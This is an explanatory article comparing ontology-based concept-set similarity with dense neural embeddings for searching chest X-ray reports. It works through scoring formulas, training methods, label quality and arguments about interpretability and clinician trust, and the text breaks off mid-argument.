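# Concept sets or dense embeddings for searching clinical reports: interpretability, auditing, cost and clinician trust

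## How a computer decides that two clinical reports are alike

Clinical retrieval means searching an archive of past medical reports, images or cases for those that resemble a new one. Researchers have developed two main ways for a computer to measure how alike two records are. In one, a neural network turns each report into a long list of numbers, and the computer compares the lists. In the other, a program picks out the medical concepts in each report, matches them to a standard vocabulary, and compares the resulting sets. Most direct comparisons of the two methods use chest X-ray reports, in which a radiologist describes the image in a section called Findings and sums up what matters in a shorter one called Impression.

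How similar two clinical reports are depends on the task. *Ontology-Based Concept Distillation for Radiology Report Retrieval and Labeling* (Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz, 2025) illustrates this with three short impressions: "lower left pneumothorax", "lower left pneumonia" and "upper right pneumothorax". (A pneumothorax is air in the space around the lung, which can make the lung collapse; pneumonia is an infection of the lung itself.) Someone who wants to locate disease will pair the two lower-left impressions, because a box drawn around the abnormality would fall in much the same place on both images, while someone looking for a particular disease will pair the two pneumothoraces. Every similarity score therefore contains a decision about what matters, whether or not its designer made that decision on purpose.

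### What people search for

The most familiar use is searching for similar cases. *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology* (Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) describes how radiologists who doubt a diagnosis search a hospital database, or a public one such as Radiopaedia, for the diseases they have in mind and compare images until one supports a conclusion. This is slow, and it works worst for uncommon conditions because the databases hold few examples of them. Automatic search can also mislead. In one of the paper's illustrations, the catalogue image that looked most like the query overall was the one the radiologist ranked as least similar in disease and severity.

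Researchers also use retrieval to collect training images for rare diseases. A program takes a few reports that describe the disease and finds similar ones in the archive, and the X-rays attached to those reports become extra examples for an image classifier. *CXR-Retrieve* (Erez, Kimhi and colleagues, 2026) adds two other uses, teaching radiologists from past cases and building patient cohorts for retrospective studies. For such a study, a researcher might want every patient with a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and a normal-sized heart. A program can also place retrieved reports in a language model's input, so that the model can draw on actual records when it writes an answer.

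These users can tolerate different mistakes. A radiologist looks at perhaps five results and needs all five to be good. A cohort builder needs nearly every matching patient and can remove wrong matches by hand. Someone collecting training images may accept a fair number of wrong ones if there are enough right ones.

### Lists of numbers

A dense embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text or an image. No single number has a stated meaning. What counts is the direction in which the whole list points, if one thinks of it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity, the usual score, is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

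cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they are at a right angle.

Suppose a network represented each impression as an arrow in two dimensions, giving "lower left pneumothorax" the numbers (4, 3), "lower left pneumonia" (12, 5) and "upper right pneumothorax" (5, 12). The arrows have lengths 5, 13 and 13. The cosine similarity of the two lower-left impressions is (4 × 12 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 63/65, or about 0.97. For the two pneumothoraces it is (4 × 5 + 3 × 12) / (5 × 13) = 56/65, or about 0.86. A search for "lower left pneumothorax" therefore returns the pneumonia before the other pneumothorax. This helps someone looking for disease in the same location, but not someone looking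 for more cases of pneumothorax, and nobody could tell from the numbers 4 and 3 why the pneumonia ranked first. Another network might rank the two results in the opposite order.

The method is convenient for large archives because the computer can embed every report in advance. A new query then needs one pass through the network and a sort by cosine. Which reports count as alike depends on where the network places their arrows, which it learns in training.

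### How CLIP and CXR-BERT learned their numbers

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, set the pattern for later models. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They first trained a network to predict each caption word by word, but it learned slowly. A simpler model, which predicted the caption's words without regard to their order, learned to recognise everyday objects three times as fast. Training the model only to match captions to images made learning another four times as fast.

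The matching exercise works on a batch of N pairs. One network embeds the images and another embeds the captions, which gives N × N possible pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of all the others. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each step involved more than a billion pairings. For each image i, the quantity that training reduces is

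−log [ exp(cos(image i, caption i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(image i, caption j)/τ) ]

and the same calculation runs from each caption to all the images. The fraction in brackets is the share of the total that goes to the right caption, and τ, the "temperature", controls how sharply small differences count. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, with only two captions to choose from, a cosine of 0.5 for the right one and 0.4 for the wrong one already gives the right one a share of 81%. Cosines of 0.8 and 0.7 would give exactly the same share. The training settles which caption comes out ahead, and it leaves the absolute size of a cosine with no fixed meaning, which is worth remembering when a search screen displays "similarity 0.83".

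Radford and colleagues describe CLIP as a simplified version of ConVIRT, a 2020 method for medical images and their accompanying text. But CLIP was trained on captions from the web, and its text network accepted at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), a limit that a full radiology report can easily exceed.

Radiology text also differs from web captions in its use of negation. In *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing*, Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues (2022) point out that people rarely caption a photograph "there is no dog in this picture", whereas radiologists routinely write "no evidence of pneumonia". (The retrieval tests examine how badly embeddings can fail on such negations.) Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues trained their text model, Microsoft's CXR-BERT (2022), in three phases.

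Boecking and colleagues first built a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens from medical abstracts, hospital notes and chest X-ray reports, in which the common radiology terms stay whole. An earlier clinical model, ClinicalBERT, broke "pneumothorax" into five fragments, p-ne-um-oth-orax, because its word list came from general English. Next they hid words at random in all three kinds of text and trained the network to fill them in. They then continued training on chest X-ray reports alone and added a matching task, in which the network had to pair each Findings section in a batch of reports with the Impression that the radiologist had written for the same study. This task was much like CLIP's, except that both sides were text. They also shuffled the sentences within each section, since their order rarely changes the meaning. Finally, they trained the network jointly with X-ray images, under the name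 BioViL, to place images and impressions in one shared space of 128 dimensions.

The training procedure doesn't define disease or specify that it matters more than location. Two reports end up close because their summaries and images were hard to tell apart. A known flaw appears when a batch contains two healthy patients whose impressions both describe a normal chest. Training treats the second patient's impression as a wrong answer for the first and pushes the two apart. Boecking and colleagues warn that normal studies are so common in radiology that random sampling produces many of these false mismatches, which can lead a model to memorise irrelevant details. CLIP and CXR-BERT are old by the standards of the field, but Nützel and colleagues still took them as the dense methods to beat, so much of the evidence on concept sets comes from comparisons with these two models.

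### Sets of concepts

The alternative starts from an ontology, a curated vocabulary of concepts with stated relations between them. The largest in medicine is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) maintains by merging many existing vocabularies. *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2026) lists about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 sources, or roughly five names per concept. The system is meant to map whatever words a doctor uses for a concept to one code, the Concept Unique Identifier (CUI). According to the NLM's *Unique Identifiers in the Metathesaurus*, a CUI consists of the letter C and seven digits, and it links all the names that mean the same thing.

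Each concept also has at least one semantic type, a broad category that is enough for a program to separate diseases from body parts. The *Pneumothorax* entry in MedGen, a US government database of medical conditions, lists the CUI C0032326 and the semantic type "Disease or Syndrome". It also lists a number from SNOMED CT, the large clinical vocabulary inside the UMLS. SNOMED CT contains more than 350,000 concepts in 19 top-level hierarchies, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT as a Health Terminology*. Nützel and colleagues restricted their system to the US edition of SNOMED CT because codes from different vocabularies sometimes conflicted or were unrelated.

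The hierarchies consist of "is a" links from narrower concepts to broader ones. Find-A-Code's *Pneumothorax 36118008*, a commercial lookup page, shows one path up from pneumothorax to disorder of the pleura and pleural cavity, then to disorder of the lower respiratory system, disorder of the respiratory system, respiratory finding and clinical finding. A program that follows these links can return a report that mentions only a pneumothorax when someone searches for pleural disorders.

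Codes also work across languages. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and Pertusa, 2019) maps Spanish chest X-ray reports onto the UMLS, using 174 findings, 19 differential diagnoses and 104 anatomical locations. Physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand, and a neural network labelled the rest.

To get from a sentence to a set, a program first has to find the relevant words, a step called entity extraction. Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, worked out a scheme for this with radiologists. It marks each relevant stretch of text as Anatomy or as an Observation, and gives each Observation an assertion status: definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. It also records relations, for instance that an observation is located at a body part. A second step, entity linking, assigns each marked stretch to a code. Applied to the invented sentence "Small right pleural effusion,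 possible pneumonia, no pneumothorax", the two steps would give something like this:

| Words in the sentence | Entity type | Assertion status | Linked concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| effusion (read together with "pleural") | Observation | present | Pleural effusion |
| pneumonia | Observation | uncertain | Pneumonia |
| pneumothorax | Observation | absent | Pneumothorax, C0032326 |
| pleural | Anatomy | none | Pleura |

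The right-hand columns are the concept set. A formula that weighs shared concepts against unshared ones can score its similarity to the set from any other report. The set records "possible" and "no" as statuses instead of words. It includes "small" and "right" only if the designer keeps their semantic types, and even then a plain set doesn't record that "right" described the effusion. The set is short enough for a doctor to check against the sentence in a few seconds.

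The extracted entities need checking. The model that Jain and colleagues trained on their scheme reached an F1 score of 0.94 for finding and classifying entities in reports from the hospital it was trained on, and 0.91 in reports from another hospital. (F1 combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the true answers it finds; 1 is perfect.) A report may contain dozens of entities, so even these scores leave mistakes in many reports, and linking adds more.

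### The reports and the labels behind the evidence

Most of the experiments draw on MIMIC-CXR, an archive of studies from the emergency department of the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with names and dates removed. Researchers generally use the version that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) presented in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. It contains 377,110 radiographs from 227,827 studies between 2011 and 2016. The archive is large and free to any researcher who signs the data agreement, but all of its reports come from one hospital, with its own templates and habits of phrasing.

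To test a search method on this archive, a researcher needs to know which reports really match, but no one has read all quarter of a million of them, so automatic labels are used instead. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, wrote a program that checks a report for 14 observations, including pneumothorax, pleural effusion, fracture and "no finding". It looks for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, uses rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and then combines the mentions into one label per observation. The label is positive if any mention is positive, and uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain. If the radiologist never mentioned the observation, the label is blank. The program checks for "cannot exclude" before "exclude", so that it marks the pneumothorax in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as uncertain rather than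 absent.

On 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand, the program scored an F1 of 0.969 for spotting mentions, 0.952 for negation and 0.848 for uncertainty, pooled over all the observations. When Johnson and colleagues had a radiologist label 687 of the Boston reports, the program still did well at spotting mentions of pneumothorax (0.970), but its F1 fell from 0.817 at Stanford to 0.473 for uncertain pneumonia, and from 0.936 to 0.400 for uncertain atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). The Boston sample contained only 62 uncertain pneumonias and 17 uncertain atelectases, so these scores are imprecise, but drops this large are hard to attribute to chance alone.

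Blank labels cause more trouble than errors do. Erez and colleagues found that 81% of all the label slots in MIMIC-CXR were blank, 12% were positive, and under 5% were confirmed negative. A researcher who wants reports without pneumonia must decide whether a blank counts as absence, and that decision can change the measured quality of a search method.

The labels also implicitly determine which of the three impressions count as alike. None of the 14 observations records where in the lung a disease lies, so "lower left pneumothorax" and "upper right pneumothorax" get the same label, and "lower left pneumonia" gets a different one. Any experiment that scores methods against these labels therefore tests detection and gives no credit for matching locations.

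### Terms, and the points in dispute

A system is interpretable by design if a person can read and follow the computation that produced its output. A post hoc explanation is produced afterwards by a separate method, such as a heat map laid over an X-ray that a neural network has already classified. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, and argue that transparent models often lack the capacity to handle complex images. A list of shared concepts shows the computation itself if the system ranked reports by those concepts, but it is a post hoc explanation if the system ranked them by cosine similarity and drew up the list later.

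Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the system computed, whether or not anyone finds it convincing. Auditability is how well a third party can reconstruct, check and correct the reasons the system returned a result. Appropriate reliance means a clinician follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. It differs from trust, which can rise while decisions get worse.

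Advocates of concept sets and advocates of dense embeddings part on five questions:

1. Which method finds the right cases, and for which task?
2. How much does a readable match explain about why a report came back?
3. Can an outsider audit the system and correct a mistake in it?
4. What does each method cost to run and to keep up to date?
5. Do clinicians who see readable matches make better decisions, or only feel surer of the ones they make?

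## The case for comparing sets of medical concepts

People who favour concept sets want doctors to be able to interpret the similarity score as well as read the retrieved reports. Nützel and colleagues, who presented their method at a 2025 workshop on machine learning in medical imaging, give two main reasons for using concept sets. The first is that embeddings are hard to interpret, which matters in a high-stakes setting like medicine. The second is that searching by cosine similarity makes no direct use of the existing structure of medical knowledge in ontologies such as the UMLS.

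### Why the score should be readable

The worry about high stakes is part of a more general argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any person to follow or if a company keeps it secret. Engineers often use a second model to produce post hoc explanations of the black box. Rudin argues that these explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

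An explanation can also predict the black box's output correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. US courts have used a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history both correlate with race, so a score based only on those two factors could have produced the same pattern. In radiology, Zech and colleagues found that their X-ray network was picking up the word "portable" on the images, which describes the equipment and not the patient's lungs. Rudin thinks nobody could have missed this in a readable model.

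Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data that already come as meaningful features. In Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the models to find faults in the data, then correcting them.

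Rudin considers a legal rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal so that whoever deploys a black box would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Under that version, black boxes would rarely if ever be allowed for these decisions.

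It is unclear how far this argument applies to clinical search, because reports are free text and Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data. Rudin also concedes that interpretable models take expert effort, partly because someone has to define the meaningful features. The UMLS already defines many of them, so concept sets look like a natural way to apply the argument. But neural networks still have to turn each report into codes, so the argument covers how two sets are compared, not how they are produced. A readable score also matters more to someone building a cohort, who will never read the thousands of reports the search left out, than to a radiologist with five results, who can read them all.

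### Features instead of distances

The idea of scoring similarity by comparing sets owes much to psychology. In the 1970s most theories of similarity represented objects as points in a space, as embedding models do, and treated closer points as more similar. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, pointed out that people's judgements of similarity break the rules of distance. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be very far apart. But Jamaica was similar to Cuba because the two are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, while Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all.

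The three impressions from the introduction fit this pattern. "Lower left pneumothorax" resembles each of the other two, which share neither a location nor a disease. With the invented arrows, the cosine between those two is (12 × 5 + 5 × 12) / (13 × 13) = 120/169, or about 0.71. Because angles also obey the triangle inequality, no other arrows could lower this score without changing the other two. The ranking is still correct as long as better matches score higher, but a user who saw "0.71" might well think the two reports had something in common.

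Tversky proposed describing each object as a set of features, with similarity rising with the features two objects share and falling with those only one of them has. He was describing human judgement rather than designing a search engine. He accepted that points in space work well for colours and tones, but thought features were better suited to faces, countries and personalities. Radiological findings are mostly either present or absent, so features suit them reasonably well, although the size of an effusion is a matter of degree.

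He also noted that a person who faces a particular task first picks out a few relevant features from everything they know about the object. For clinical reports, a program has to pick out the features.

### From a report to a set of codes

Nützel and colleagues begin with RadGraph-XL, a 2024 successor to the RadGraph extraction model. The original RadGraph scheme treats modifiers as entities. "Small" is an Observation, and the Modify relation links it to "effusion". "Left" is an Anatomy entity. Jain and colleagues chose this over separate categories for modifiers because a modifier can itself be modified, and because a simpler scheme was easier for the radiologists to annotate with. The Suggestive Of relation links an observation to another that the radiologist inferred from it. When Jain and colleagues ran their model over 220,763 Boston reports, it found about 6.2 million entities, or 28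 per report. It marked 23% of the observations as definitely absent, so a method that mishandled negation would often make errors.

Nützel and colleagues run RadGraph-XL twice, once on the whole report and once on each sentence separately, because they found that using both contexts made the entities and their assertion statuses more accurate. They also add a simple rule for short phrases made of a noun and one modifier, which RadGraph-XL tends to wrongly mark as absent.

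In "No consolidations in the lung", the extraction model marks the consolidations as absent but gives the lung no status, because the lung itself isn't missing. Keeping only what is present would reduce the impression to the single entity "lung". Nützel and colleagues therefore pass the negation on to every related entity and negate any body part that has no positive observation attached. A negated "lung" in their sets effectively means that the report describes nothing abnormal there.

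The program then gives each entity a code using SapBERT, a text model that Liu, Shareghi and colleagues presented in *Self-Alignment Pretraining for Biomedical Entity Representations* (2020). They started from about 9.7 million entries in the UMLS, each consisting of a name and its CUI, and drew up 11.8 million pairs of names with the same CUI. Training raised the cosine similarity of names for the same concept and lowered it for names of different concepts. Most pairs add little to training because the names are obviously related, like "hydroxychlorochin" and "hydroxychloroquine", but others look nothing alike, such as "hydroxychloroquine" and its brand name, "Plaquenil". So at each step Liu and colleagues trained only on the hard cases, in which a name for another concept was closer than the true synonym, or almost as close. The finished model links a new phrase to a concept by finding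 the nearest name.

SapBERT encodes a name without the sentence around it. Nützel and colleagues partly make up for this by looking up each entity twice, first alone and then with the words that modify it or that it modifies. "Effusion" alone should lead to a general concept, and "right pleural effusion" to a more specific one. For each lookup, the program retrieves the 128 closest entries from SNOMED CT and removes those with the wrong semantic type, allowing four types for observations and five for anatomy. This can stop "mass" in a chest report from linking to the physical quantity, for example. The entity gets the code of the closest remaining entry.

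So the pipeline does use a dense model and cosine similarity. But that model, SapBERT, matches a phrase of a few words with a named concept, and a doctor can see at a glance whether it matched "effusion" with the right one. CXR-BERT, used as a search engine, compares entire reports, so there are no individual phrase matches for the doctor to check.

The last step allows for synonyms. Most synonyms already share a CUI, but the UMLS also links some separate codes by a synonym relation. Nützel and colleagues build a graph of UMLS relations, and if a path made up only of synonym relations leads from a code in the query to a code in the candidate report, they add the candidate's code to the query's set for that comparison. They don't mention removing the original code. If it stays, two reports that each contain a single code, where the two codes are synonyms, have one code in common and one left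 over. They then score 1/2 instead of 1 by the formula derived below.

The same graph can narrow a search. The program finds every code within ten links of the query's codes and considers only reports that contain at least one of them. According to Nützel and colleagues, this step has little effect on the results, and users can leave it out.

### Deriving the score

Let A be the set of codes in the query and B the set in a candidate report. |A ∩ B| is the number of codes they share, |A \ B| the number found only in A, and |B \ A| the number found only in B. The Tversky index, which Tversky called the ratio model, is

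S(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / ( |A ∩ B| + α |A \ B| + β |B \ A| )

Different values of α and β give several familiar measures. If both are 1, the denominator is the number of distinct codes in the two reports combined, and the score is the Jaccard index, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. If both are 1/2, the denominator is (|A| + |B|) / 2, because |A| = |A ∩ B| + |A \ B| and |B| = |A ∩ B| + |B \ A|. The score is then the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|). If α = 1 and β = 0, the score is |A ∩ B| / |A|, often called containment, which is the fraction of A's codes that are also in B.

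Unequal values make the score depend on direction, as Tversky intended. Nützel and colleagues give the example of a search for "animal" that returns "whale", which would be more surprising than a search for "whale" that returned "animal". Many applications need the same score both ways, however, so they adopt a symmetric version that Jimenez, Becerra and Gelbukh (2013), in *SOFTCARDINALITY-CORE*, had devised for comparing short texts:

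S(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / ( |A ∩ B| + β (α a + (1 − α) b) )

Here a is the smaller of the two differences, |A \ B| and |B \ A|, and b is the larger. Nützel and colleagues set α to 0 and β to 1, which removes the smaller difference altogether:

S(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / ( |A ∩ B| + b )

Adding the number of shared codes to the larger difference gives the size of the larger set. The score is therefore the number of shared codes divided by the size of the larger set, which anyone can work out by hand.

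Because the score drops the smaller difference, it can fail to penalise unrelated findings. Suppose a query contains four findings. One candidate has two of them and nothing else, and another has the same two plus two unrelated findings. Both score 2/4. The Jaccard index would give 2/4 to the first candidate and 2/6 to the second, which seems closer to what most radiologists would want. Nützel and colleagues justify their choice by Tversky's result that people compare a variant with a prototype differently from how they compare a prototype with a variant. But their score is symmetric, so it cannot reflect that difference. The better defence is that their version did at least as well as the alternative in their tests, though any advantage was very small.

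That alternative has the wrong name. Nützel and colleagues call it the Jaccard index and give its settings as α = 0.5 and β = 1. In their own symmetric equation those values produce

|A ∩ B| / ( |A ∩ B| + ½ |A \ B| + ½ |B \ A| )

which is the Dice coefficient. Jimenez and colleagues state this outright: with α at 0.5, a β of 1 gives Dice and a β of 2 gives Jaccard. The slip matters little for a plain search. Since Jaccard = Dice / (2 − Dice), any pair with a higher Dice coefficient also has a higher Jaccard index, and both put the reports in the same order. The orders can differ only once a penalty for contradictions enters the formula.

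Nützel and colleagues also call their measure a distance, although it runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Anyone who reimplements it will need to sort the results from highest to lowest to put the closest matches first.

### Weighing disease against location

The formula so far counts every code equally. Nützel and colleagues add a preference weight for each semantic type, which a designer sets to suit the task, and a term for contradictions. If W(X) is the total weight of the codes in a set X, the final score is

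D(A, B) = W(A ∩ B) / ( W(A ∩ B) + max( W(A \ B), W(B \ A) ) + W(contradictions) )

The three impressions show what the weights do. If each word gets one code and "lower", "upper", "left" and "right" count as anatomy, the first impression is {lower, left, pneumothorax}, the second {lower, left, pneumonia} and the third {upper, right, pneumothorax}. With all weights at 1, the two lower-left impressions share two codes and each has one that the other lacks, so they score 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3. The two pneumothorax impressions share one code and each has two that the other lacks, so they score 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3. A designer who cares only about disease sets the anatomy weight to 0. The two lower-left impressions then score 0 / (0 + 1) = 0, and the two pneumothorax impressions score 1 / (1 + 0) = 1.

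Intermediate weights are possible too. If anatomy has weight w and disease has weight 1, the lower-left pair scores 2w / (2w + 1) and the pneumothorax pair scores 1 / (1 + 2w):

| Weight of anatomy | Both lower left, different disease | Both pneumothorax, different location |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ranking flips at w = 1/2. "Lower left pneumonia" and "upper right pneumothorax" score 0 at every weight. The strongest argument for concept sets is that a few numbers determine what counts as similar, and a hospital can write them down, debate them and change them without retraining anything, whereas an embedding model learns what counts as similar from its training data.

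The weights are coarse, though, because they apply to whole semantic types. A designer can rank diseases above body parts but can't rank a dangerous disease above a trivial one of the same type. Tversky's own theory would allow this, because it weights each feature separately, based on factors such as intensity, familiarity or information content. Nützel and colleagues consider the relevant types "mostly easy to decide" for a given task. That is plausible for their example, but less so for a search where location and disease both matter somewhat. They offer no method for choosing between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, although the two would put the pairs in the table in opposite orders.

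### When one report denies what another affirms

Nützel and colleagues define a contradiction as a case where the query negates an observation that is present in the candidate. They don't explain how they include negated codes in the sets. The following example assumes that every code carries its assertion status, so "pneumonia, absent" and "pneumonia, present" are different elements and do not match.

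The query "lower left pneumothorax, no pneumonia" has four elements: lower, left, pneumothorax (present) and pneumonia (absent). One candidate report reads "lower left pneumothorax and pneumonia", and another reads only "lower left pneumothorax". Each shares three elements with the query, and in each case the larger set difference is one element. Without a contradiction term, both would score 3 / (3 + 1) = 3/4, even though the first report describes a patient with a disease that the query rules out. The contradiction adds 1 to the first report's denominator and lowers its score to 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 3/5, so the report that doesn't mention pneumonia ranks first.

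These scores depend on whether the sets include negated codes. If negated codes were left out and counted only towards contradictions, the first candidate would still score 3/5, but the second would score a perfect 1. Two normal reports that contained only negated findings would both become empty sets, and the formula would give 0/0. Since normal studies are common in chest radiology, keeping negated codes in the sets seems the more sensible reading.

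The final score is no longer symmetric, because only a concept negated in the query can produce a contradiction. If "lower left pneumothorax and pneumonia" is the query and the report that rules out pneumonia is the candidate, the query negates nothing, so there is no contradiction and the score goes back up to 3/4. This may not matter to someone who always uses a query to search an archive, but it undoes the symmetry that Nützel and colleagues worked to secure.

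Nützel and colleagues describe the contradiction term as a heuristic. A designer might reasonably want a stronger penalty, since the current one for a contradicted diagnosis is no larger than the weight of one extra code.

### Path distance and information content

Counting exact matches ignores the ontology's hierarchy. A report of pneumothorax and a report of another pleural disorder have no code in common for their main finding, although the hierarchy places both under the same heading. Two earlier families of measures use the hierarchy, and Nützel and colleagues explain why they adopted neither.

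Path-based measures count the links between two concepts. Two disorders directly below the same parent are two links apart, one up and one down. But the UMLS relation graph consists of thousands of separate pieces, so most pairs of concepts have no path between them. Where a path exists, its length means little because some branches of medicine are divided more finely than others. Two links might separate near-synonyms in one branch and very different diseases in another. Nützel and colleagues tried a path-based search as a baseline, and on average it did worse than every other method they tested.

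Information content addresses the problem of uneven branches. A concept that covers few mentions is more informative than one that covers many:

IC(c) = −log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of mentions in some large collection that refer to c or to anything below it in the hierarchy. In the version that Philip Resnik proposed in the 1990s, the similarity of two concepts is the information content of their closest common ancestor. Suppose that disorders of the pleura made up 1 in 16 mentions and disorders of the respiratory system 1 in 2. With logarithms to base 2, two pleural disorders would score 4. A pleural disorder and a respiratory disorder from elsewhere in the lung would score only 1, however many links lay between them.

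This works for two concepts, but a report contains dozens. To compare two sets, the program must find the closest common ancestor for every pairing of a code in one set with a code in the other. At 28 codes per report, the average number of entities that Jain and colleagues found, that means 784 searches of the graph for each pair of reports, and about 170 million to compare one query with the whole Boston archive. Nützel and colleagues judged information content too slow to be workable in this form and left it out of their tests, though it might have ranked the reports better. The measure may deserve another look, because a programmer could avoid much of the work by computing the similarity of each pair of codes once and storing it.

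The final formula uses exact matching, with allowances for synonyms and contradictions. It has no term for hierarchical relationships, although Nützel and colleagues write that their measure accounts for them. Looking up each entity both alone and in context helps somewhat, because "right pleural effusion" and "left pleural effusion" can then share the code for "effusion" even if their specific codes differ. But the measure still gives no credit for the relationship between a pneumothorax and a different pleural disorder.

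Jimenez and colleagues gave such credit through soft cardinality, a way of counting a set's elements that treats similar ones as overlapping. Three very similar elements count as slightly more than 1, and three very different ones as slightly less than 3. In the simplest version, each element contributes 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all the elements, including itself. Two findings with a similarity of 0.5 would each contribute 1/1.5, for a total of 1.33. Nützel and colleagues adopted the symmetric formula without soft cardinality. Adding it would require calculating a similarity for every pair of codes, which they were trying to avoid, and would make the score harder to check by hand.

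Nützel and colleagues rely more on the hierarchy when they use their sets to relabel the Boston archive. Their program compares the name of each code in a report with the names of the disease labels. If none fits, it moves up to the parent concept and tries again, so a specific diagnosis can still receive a broad label. The program then considers the existing CheXpert labels, the new labels, their overlap and their union, and keeps whichever set contains the largest share of the report's codes. On plain sets, the union always scores at least as high as the other options, because adding labels cannot reduce the number of matches. Whether the program ever chooses another option must depend on how it breaks ties and how it treats labels that disagree about whether a finding is present.

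## The case for dense embeddings trained on clinical distinctions

A set of codes can record only what its vocabulary covers. The pipeline that Nützel and colleagues built assigns every phrase the closest permitted entry in SNOMED CT, so a phrase with no true counterpart gets a code that is too broad or wrong. A neural network can embed any sentence, including one that no vocabulary editor foresaw. The embedding may still be poor, but the sentence does not have to fit an existing category.

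Exact matching also represents differences of degree poorly. If "mild", "moderate" and "severe" each have a code, the set formula makes mild equally distant from moderate and severe. Embeddings can be any distance apart, so a network can place mild effusions near moderate ones and far from severe ones. A hospital that has stored embeddings for searching can also use them to sort and label reports.

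The biggest advantage of dense embeddings is that engineers can improve them with further training. A model trained in the ordinary way, by matching images or summaries to reports, learns clinical distinctions only indirectly, and it can learn the wrong ones from the false mismatches that Boecking and colleagues warned about. Obaido, Mienye and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Contrastive Learning in Medical AI*, warn that such mismatches can also make a model perform worse on later tasks. The best case for dense embeddings therefore rests on newer models, whose designers specify during training which differences matter.

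### How much further training helps

Even without such instructions, training on radiology text greatly improves search results. In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained ModernBERT, a general-purpose text network, on the Findings and Impression sections of three chest X-ray collections. They tested it on reports that each had one of five labels, such as edema (fluid in the lungs), and counted a result as correct if it shared the query's label. The share of correct results among the top five rose from 39.4% to 60.3%, compared with about 20% for random picks. However, each run used only ten queries, and matching side or severity did not affect the score.

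Erez and colleagues trained on the clinical statements themselves. They started from CXR-CLIP, a CLIP-style model for chest X-rays, and wrote short captions such as "edema and no consolidation" from each image's labels. They scored each pair of captions by subtracting the number of conflicting findings from the number of matching ones. Training moved an image's embedding towards captions that had a positive score with its own caption and away from those that had a negative score.

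The trained model did much better on compound searches. For queries of the form "A and B", the share of correct images in the top five rose from 11.1% to 19.6%, and for "A and no B" it rose from 20.0% to 42.0%. For queries for a single finding, it fell from 50.0% to 48.0%.

Most of the improvement on "A and no B" came from finding A more often, not from a better grasp of negation. Erez and colleagues accepted "no B" unless the labels confirmed B, so a result could fail only by lacking a confirmed A or by showing both findings. Before training, 2.7% of CXR-CLIP's results showed both and about 77% lacked a confirmed A. After training, those figures were 1.6% and about 56%. The words "and no B" had mainly disrupted the search for A, and training partly repaired that. The scoring rule also misses some contradictions. "Edema and no consolidation" and "edema and consolidation" agree on edema and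 conflict on consolidation, so the pair scores zero and never receives the extra push that the method reserves for contradictions.

A smaller experiment also found that training on opposites helps. Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, paired X-rays that showed a pleural effusion with X-rays that didn't, and trained the model to distinguish the two descriptions. Retrieval accuracy rose by nearly 15% on negated and compound prompts and fell slightly on positive ones. The test covered one finding and 70 images.

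### Should accuracy come before explanation?

If training can make dense models more accurate, a hospital might accept that nobody can interpret them. Bioethicists have defended this position for medical AI in general.

Their argument begins with why people expect explanations from experts. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will carry its load because engineers understand the causes almost completely. Doctors rarely understand causes that well. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors had good reason to prescribe both because patients got better.

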